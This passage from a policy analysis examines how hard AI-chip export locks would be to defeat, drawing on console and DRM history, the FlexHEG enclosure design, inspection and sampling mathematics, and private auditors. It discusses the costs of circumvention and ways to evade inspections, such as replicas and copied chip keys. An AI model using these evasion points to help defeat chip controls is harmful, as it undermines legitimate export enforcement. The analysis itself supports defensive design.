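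"Fails" is just as vague, because some breaks affect far more devices than others. DeCSS let anyone with a computer copy DVDs. The Switch flaw exposed one console in eight, and the Xbox One defeat has so far exposed few consoles beyond those of skilled researchers. If "fails" means that someone eventually defeats one unit, the argument's conclusion is probably right, but it doesn't follow that smugglers could cheaply unlock thousands of chips while they were still valuable.

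### Online bans and anti-circumvention law

Console makers back up the lock by looking for modified consoles on their online services and banning them. In November 2009 Microsoft banned as many as a million Xbox 360s, according to press estimates. A banned console still played games offline, but its owner could no longer use it to play against friends online. For many owners, losing online play was worse than paying for a few games.

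Microsoft later built this idea into Azure Sphere, a system for securing small internet-connected devices. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a secured MCU* explains that each device must prove about once a day that it is running genuine, up-to-date software. If it fails, it can connect only to Microsoft's update service. Each device creates its own private keys during manufacture and never reveals them, so there is no central list of keys to steal and no master key from which to calculate them, as there was with HDCP. The same precaution would suit a location check, since a thief with a central list of chip keys could produce valid replies for every chip on it.

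Bans would work less well on diverted AI chips, because a data centre in China can train a model without connecting to any service that Nvidia controls.

The law also supports these locks. The law firm Finnegan notes that hackers usually overcome DRM quickly, and that Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998 to make up for this. Revision Legal's *DMCA and Video Game Console Repair* explains that the Act bans getting around an access control and trafficking in tools designed to do so. In January 2011, Sony sued George Hotz, who had published a PlayStation 3 key, and he settled within months by agreeing not to do it again. Gary Bowser, a Canadian who belonged to a group that sold devices for modifying the Switch and other consoles, received a 40-month prison sentence in 2022.

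Such cases punish the people who turn a difficult attack into a cheap product, but they rarely stop the leaked secret from circulating. Dozens of websites still hosted DeCSS after the New York judgment, and the Norwegian courts acquitted one of its creators.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act probably wouldn't protect a check built into AI chips. It covers locks on copyrighted works, and in 2004 two federal appeals courts refused to let manufacturers use it against makers of compatible printer cartridges and garage-door remotes. Export-control law might cover some of the same conduct, but Congress could settle the question by explicitly banning tools for defeating the check. Even then, American courts couldn't easily reach a repair shop in Shenzhen. The ban would mostly deter resellers, engineers and cloud companies in countries that cooperate with the United States.

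### How AI chips differ from consoles

The most obvious difference from consoles makes chip locks look weaker, because defeating them would have to cost far more. Microsoft wanted an attack to cost more than $600. To make smuggling unprofitable, defeating the lock on a B300 would have had to cost about $9,000 per chip in late 2025 and up to $350,000 by late November 2026, or 15 to almost 600 times Microsoft's target.

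The adversary would also be richer than the hobbyists who attacked consoles, and might have a state's help. A well-equipped company can study a rival's security for its own purposes without telling anyone, as a dispute in satellite television shows. EchoStar, an American broadcaster, accused NDS, which supplied DirecTV's security, of cracking EchoStar's access card in a laboratory in Israel and leaking the result to pirates. NDS acknowledged that its engineers had analysed the card but denied the leak, and in 2008 a California jury rejected most of EchoStar's claims.

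Public defeats are a poor measure of private ones. 3mdeb reports that Chen described a group who bought several Xbox consoles and defeated some of their protections in a laboratory. This was in 2019, the same year Chen said that nobody had cracked the console for piracy or cheating. Both statements can be true if the laboratory work was too expensive to be useful to pirates. A similar problem affects the iPhone, which CNAS cites as a precedent for on-chip controls. *A new unpatchable flaw in Apple chips opens the door* (Belic, 2026) reports that a company that sells hacking tools to government agencies has published a flaw in older Apple chips. Such a company has good commercial reasons to keep a flaw quiet while its tools depend on it. A smuggler who could defeat a chip lock would have even less reason to announce it, so a first secret defeat would probably come sooner than the times in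 the table.

Thousands of enthusiasts could afford to ruin a Switch, but few can afford to ruin a $30,000 AI chip. Fewer people will therefore study AI chips for fun, which helps protect them, but fewer will also find and report flaws unless someone pays for the chips. High prices also leave more money for defence. An extra $20 of security hardware would add 4% to the cost of a $500 console, but less than 0.1% to that of a $30,000 chip.

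### One copied film and ten thousand chips

Other differences favour the chip lock. A pirate who decrypts one film can share it with everyone, so someone only has to break the protection once. Nobody can copy an H100's computing power, so a buyer who wants 10,000 working chips has to obtain 10,000 and bypass the lock on each one.

Chips can't be copied and shared like films, but how much that helps to protect them depends on the kind of flaw. Some methods of attack can be shared, as with the Nintendo Switch, where anyone with an affected console could use a flaw that others had found. An attack that needs skilled work on every unit is much harder to spread.

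Suppose an attack costs $5 million to develop and a buyer wants 10,000 unlocked B300s, at the late-2025 US price of about $62,500 each. If software can exploit the flaw for $10 per chip, unlocking costs the buyer $510 per chip, including development. If each chip instead needs two days of a technician's time, at a total cost of $2,000, and one in twenty is ruined, the cost rises to about $5,900. That is more than ten times as much, but still less than the $9,000 per chip that smugglers could have afforded in late 2025.

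Time might be a bigger obstacle than money. The work would take about 21,000 technician-days, so 50 technicians would need well over a year, during which newer chips would come out and the old ones would become less useful to the buyer. Ansari thinks that physical attacks by better-equipped adversaries would be "selective rather than industrial", which fits this kind of attack. However, a military laboratory that needs only 200 chips could unlock them in about two weeks with 30 technicians. The lock would be a much better barrier to commercial buyers who need huge numbers of chips.

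A governance check may also be easier to make work than copy protection. DRM fails as soon as someone copies the film, but a location check only has to give BIS a reason to look for the chip. Disabling the check gives BIS that reason, so an owner who wants to avoid suspicion has to keep sending convincing replies month after month. Console makers' bans show that detection can work after the lock has failed, as long as the maker can still monitor the device. Detection fails, however, if the owner can copy the chip's key.

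### What lifetime to plan for

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that there is little evidence on how well tamper-proofing works in practice. The eight locks provide only a rough starting point. If a new lock were typical of this group, its chance of being broken within three years would be about 60%, but with only eight cases, the data are consistent with anything from about 25% to 90%. The cases also aren't a random sample, since people tend to remember locks that failed.

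Experience seems to matter in securing a device against its owner. Microsoft needed three consoles and twelve years to get from the first Xbox to the Xbox One. The first licence check on an AI chip might be closer in security to the first Xbox, unless its designers hire people who have already built protections against hostile owners.

It is easier to predict how a protection is likely to fail than when. Design errors, leaked keys or flaws in start-up code contributed to seven of the eight defeats, and only the Xbox One was defeated by a physical fault alone. Reviewers can look for ordinary mistakes before a chip goes on sale, so the record is more encouraging than the number of failures suggests. They can do less about physical faults, especially in code that nobody can change afterwards. The Xbox One shows why designers should keep that code as small as possible and make everything else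 replaceable.

Changing the lock's design regularly may matter as much as making it strong. Suppose that the world's total AI computing power doubles every nine months, that every new chip has the same lock, and that someone defeats it after three years. About 94% of computing power would then be in chips with the broken lock, because most of it would have been added during those three years. If the designers had introduced a different lock after 18 months, only about 19% would be affected. O'Gara and colleagues recommend varied designs for this reason. The benefit would disappear if the new lock had the same flaw, as happened when Microsoft changed the first Xbox's key but not the hardware around it.

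Under the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, Commerce's first estimate of the cost of defeating the checks would not be due until about a year after the latest date for making them compulsory. Someone could defeat a check before then, since two of the eight locks in the table failed in less than a year and the Switch lasted only a month longer.

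## Whether inspection and tamper-evident hardware can close the gaps

Even if someone eventually breaks the controls on an AI chip, an inspector may still be able to detect the tampering. Seals, site visits and random checks can catch much of what a remote check misses, but only where inspectors can reach the chips. These measures suit a data centre in Malaysia that wants to keep buying from Nvidia, but do nothing about a laboratory in China that already has smuggled chips.

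### Preventing tampering and revealing it

A safe is tamper-resistant because it is hard to open. The foil under the cap of a medicine bottle is only tamper-evident, because anyone can break it but the next person will notice. Tamper-responsive hardware reacts when someone opens the device, for example by erasing the chip's keys or permanently disabling the chip.

A tamper-evident seal deters only owners who expect an inspection and fear the result. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) therefore distinguishes covert adversaries, who cheat only if they think they can hide it, from overt ones, who don't mind being discovered. Its example of covert cheating is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. Tamper evidence might have deterred Volkswagen, but a device facing an overt adversary has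 to be tamper-responsive.

Many researchers take nuclear safeguards as their model. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts declared material, visits sites and uses seals and cameras. It can't physically stop a government from diverting uranium, but these measures mean the government can't be confident of diverting any unnoticed. Ansari argues that controls on AI chips should meet this standard instead of having to be unbreakable. A state laboratory could break into individual chips, but doing that to thousands of them would be implausibly expensive.

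The comparison with the IAEA has limits. Chips aren't radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders can't find them. The IAEA also works with the consent of the states it inspects, whereas BIS would be checking foreign companies on behalf of one government. And inspections of declared sites miss undeclared ones. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the IAEA's early reliance on such inspections is one reason it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1990s. They conclude that inspectors of AI chips also need other sources of information.

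### What each kind of owner could defeat

Ansari sorts adversaries into commercial companies, well-resourced groups without a state behind them, and states. The table applies this reasoning to the main protections.

| Protection | Commercial company | Well-resourced group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware and start-up checks | Should hold if well made | Vulnerable to physical attacks on selected chips | Unlikely to hold |
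| Small licence blocks spread across the chip | Should hold if the logic has no flaws | Doubtful | Unlikely to hold on individual chips |
| Sealed enclosure | Should hold | Better, because the defences are in one place | Should at least leave evidence |
| Inspections and a chip registry | Should reveal most diversion | Should reveal most diversion | Could reveal attacks on many chips |

The licence blocks are doubtful because each would have only about 40,000 transistors, which Ansari thinks leaves little room for the defences that payment cards need. An enclosure can have stronger defences because it has only one boundary to protect.

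Most of the people in the public smuggling cases look more like a reseller with a secret buyer (the first column) than a military laboratory (the last), so protections that a state could defeat may still stop much of the trade.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, smaller processor. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed the design. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a fuller version, which appeared in April 2025.

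The small processor, called the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre, so all data and instructions would have to pass through it. It could sign statements about the chip's approximate location, how much computation went into a model, or how the model scored on a safety test. Its owner or a group of governments could also program it to enforce rules, such as refusing to run without a licence. Its design would be public so that buyers could check it for backdoors.

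Software alone could in theory prove some of the same claims, but the Institute for Progress's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes the cryptography this requires as "egregiously expensive" for AI.

Each chip handles only a tiny part of a large training run, so in this design each guarantee processor would keep a list of how much work every chip had contributed and send it along with the data. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and passes it back. A running total would count the first 2,000 twice and reach 5,000, while the list would give the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes.

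But the processor can't detect how a result will be used. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a search for software flaws looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

The enclosure would be hard to build. Similar enclosures already protect small cryptographic devices, often with a conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if someone cuts it. In April 2025, only four products had the highest rating under the relevant US standard. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures. AI chips also produce far more heat than those devices, up to 1,200 watts for a B200, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through.

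Repairs are another difficulty. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, technicians would have to open about 3.5% of sealed eight-chip servers each year, and 28% of sealed 72-chip racks. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to develop, but each repair would expose more chips.

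They divide the unsolved work into four projects:

| Project | What the team would have to do | Estimated work |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Adapt seals, locks and cameras to data centres without obstructing repairs | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | Assess existing network components, and design an open processor | 12–44 person-years |
| Record of computation | Describe work spread over many chips and verify the description | About 24 person-years |
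| Automatic checks | Work out from the records whether the owner kept the rules | 4 person-years for basic rules, 10 or more for complex ones |

The work would take at least 40 person-years, and perhaps more than 90, and cost $10 million to $100 million. Deployment could take two to four years if the parts fit existing servers. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if chipmakers had to build the parts into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI development.

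*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* set a goal of having FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks out of reach. Part of the expected demand has also gone. The paper described the AI Diffusion Rule, which set strict security conditions for some foreign data centres, as a possible incentive for companies to develop the technology, but BIS decided the following month not to enforce the rule.

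### Designs and prototypes in 2026

In April 2026 Ansari reported that nobody had manufactured a FlexHEG device or tested one against physical attack. A demonstration unit was being built in 2024 from ordinary parts costing less than $5,000, but its designers did not intend it to meet all the security requirements.

VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a commercial product announced in January 2026, encrypts all the connections among its 72 GPUs. This makes it harder to read or alter data moving between chips, but it doesn't put a tamper-evident seal around the chips themselves.

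Other designs do not rely on the AI chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitored gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway would record a digital fingerprint of everything that passed through. An auditor could later demand the original data, check it against the fingerprint, and have a separate secure facility test whether the declared work could have produced it.

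Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration device. The gateway should make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not stop the training itself. The gateway works only if inspectors make sure there is no other way out.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also requires physical security. Guards and inspectors would check that the monitoring devices were correctly installed, and the system would never rely solely on seals or hardware keys. The design is still being improved on paper and has not yet been tested against attacks in a laboratory. Inspections would be more informative with either design, but they would still be needed.

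### Site visits, video and return requests

Avellar and Grunewald describe four physical checks that could begin within about a year. Their ratings are judgements, not test results.

| Check | What happens | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | Inspectors compare a sample of chips with a list of what should be there | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Inspectors watch live video and give staff unscripted tasks | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only |
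| Directed video tour | Staff carry a camera wherever the auditor tells them | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | The owner sends a particular chip to a US embassy or trade office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours | High | Relatively invasive |

A "high" rating means that even a state-linked buyer would find the check difficult to evade. That seems generous for an ordinary site visit, given the dummy servers in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors verify the identity of the staff they meet, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should also check that the machines work. In the strongest version, they would switch on a sample of chips and request a signed reply from each, which would make the high rating easier to defend.

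The main worry about video is that AI can now generate convincing fake footage of a data centre. Unpredictable instructions make faking harder, as do cameras that sign their footage and film one another. Both video methods are still weaker than a visit, but they are useful for following up a missed ping without sending anyone abroad.

Return requests are new to export control. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a central registry of chips and their owners, then ask the owners to send in those chips. It could lend replacements while it examined the originals. A recognised courier would help show where each parcel was sent from. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

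The burden may be small for servers with separate cards, since data centres already replace faulty chips. It would be greater for Nvidia's newer racks. Each tray in these racks holds four GPUs and their supporting processors, according to Petrie and Aarne, so a request for one chip might take the whole tray out of service.

### Why 59 chips can be enough

An inspector doesn't have to check every chip. If a share *f* of a buyer's chips is missing and the inspector picks *n* at random from the full list, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is

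1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 5% are missing, checking 59 gives 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. It hardly matters whether the buyer has 2,000 chips or 200,000.

The share missing matters much more. If 1% of the chips are missing, the inspector needs to check 299 for the same 95% chance of finding one missing. A military project might need only 200 chips. If they came from a buyer with 100,000, a check of 59 would have only an 11% chance of finding one missing, and reaching 95% would take about 1,500 checks. Sampling therefore works well against large commercial diversion but often misses small thefts from large owners.

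The calculation also assumes that the inspector has a complete list, arrives without warning and recognises every replica. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the same 59 checks may find much less:

| Situation, with 5% of chips normally missing | Chance that 59 checks reveal it |
|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 95% |
| Replicas fill the gaps and the inspector recognises half of them | 78% |
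| Replicas fill the gaps and the inspector recognises one in ten | 26% |
| The owner knows the date and only 0.5% are missing that day | 26% |
| The inspector has no list and picks from the chips on site | 0% |

The last row shows why a registry matters. Inspectors who choose from the chips in the racks can never choose one that has been removed, however many they check. They might notice that a building is far too small for the number of chips its owner bought, but that would reveal only very large diversions. An incomplete registry causes a similar problem, because the chips most likely to be missing from it are those whose sale nobody reported.

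Honest owners are sometimes missing chips too. If 1% of an owner's chips are away for repair, a sample of 59 will include at least one of them 45% of the time. BIS would have to treat a missing chip as a reason to ask for the repair record, not as proof of smuggling.

Return requests can spread the sample over time. Requesting five chips a month would have a 23% chance of exposing the diversion of 5% of a company's chips in the first month and a 95% chance within a year. That might be soon enough to stop the company's later orders, but it would be too late to recover the first diverted chips.

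### BIS and private auditors

The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The money has to cover the agency's work on all controlled goods, not just AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald say that even the full amount would not close the agency's resource gap, and that its technology is outdated.

If each visit needed two inspectors and each inspector could make 40 visits a year, visiting 1,000 data centres once a year would take 50 full-time inspectors. At a hypothetical $20,000 per visit, the visits would cost $20 million, or about 4% of the requested budget. Finding trained inspectors and getting permission to enter foreign data centres might be harder than finding the money.

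Avellar and Grunewald would therefore let BIS accredit private auditors to do many of the checks. Auditors with local expertise could also check business records that an official in Washington would struggle to obtain. No such accreditation system exists yet, though IAPS has published a separate proposal for one.

Auditors may depend on the companies they inspect. If a data centre chooses and pays its own auditor, a strict auditor risks losing the client to a lenient one. The alleged use of a "friendly" auditor at Super Micro illustrates the danger. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors at random and paying them from an industry-financed common fund.

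BIS could also repeat some of the audits itself. If it rechecked 5% of sites at random, an auditor that had wrongly approved 20 sites would have a 64% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. That should be a strong deterrent if the rechecks are thorough and the auditor would lose its accreditation if caught.

### What the physical checks cover

Physical checks are most useful against two weaknesses of location pings. A copied chip key is enough to produce a valid signature, but not to meet a request to return the chip. When a chip doesn't reply, an inspector can find out whether it is in storage, broken or gone. Seals could also reveal whether an owner has opened the hardware that produces a usage report, although they can't show that the report was correct.

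An owner may refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. BIS could do the same and stop further sales to the company. This would be a serious threat to a cloud provider that needs new chips every year, but not to a front company that already has everything it ordered.

Rented chips remain a problem because they may all be in the right building with their seals intact, whoever is using them. Identifying the users requires an audit of the rented capacity. Chips in transit are also hard to cover. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a sample of them through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records, but rate this check low because documents are easy to forge.

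None of these measures can reach the chips already in China. Only a tamper-responsive enclosure would still work there, and nobody can add one to a chip that a smuggler has already delivered. Even with new chips, the owner could spend years trying to defeat the enclosure. A talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, warned that tamper-evident enclosures offer limited protection against an attacker with unlimited time.

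For undeclared data centres, Baker and colleagues instead recommend whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work, which don't depend on new technology. These methods are more likely to expose a scheme that needs dozens of people than one run by a small, loyal group.

### What a pilot would have to show

A pilot could start with a few dozen volunteer data centres in Southeast Asia, a complete registry of their chips, and simple seals on some of the servers. The organisers should secretly replace some chips with replicas and compare how many each method finds. They should also test site visits with and without signed replies from the chips, since the replies may matter more than the number of inspectors.

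Private auditors and BIS staff should inspect the same sites separately. If BIS found problems at ten sites and the auditors reported problems at only four of those, the accreditation scheme would need changing before anyone relied on it. Data centres should choose some of the auditors and BIS should choose the others, to measure how much the conflict of interest affects what auditors report.

Paid attackers should test the seals separately by trying to open servers and close them again without leaving a trace. Petrie and Aarne note that attackers have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, so one success would not be surprising. The test should measure how long each server takes and how many the team can open before an inspector notices. The pilot should run for at least a year, because ordinary repairs will also break seals, and inspectors will have to tell repairs from tampering.
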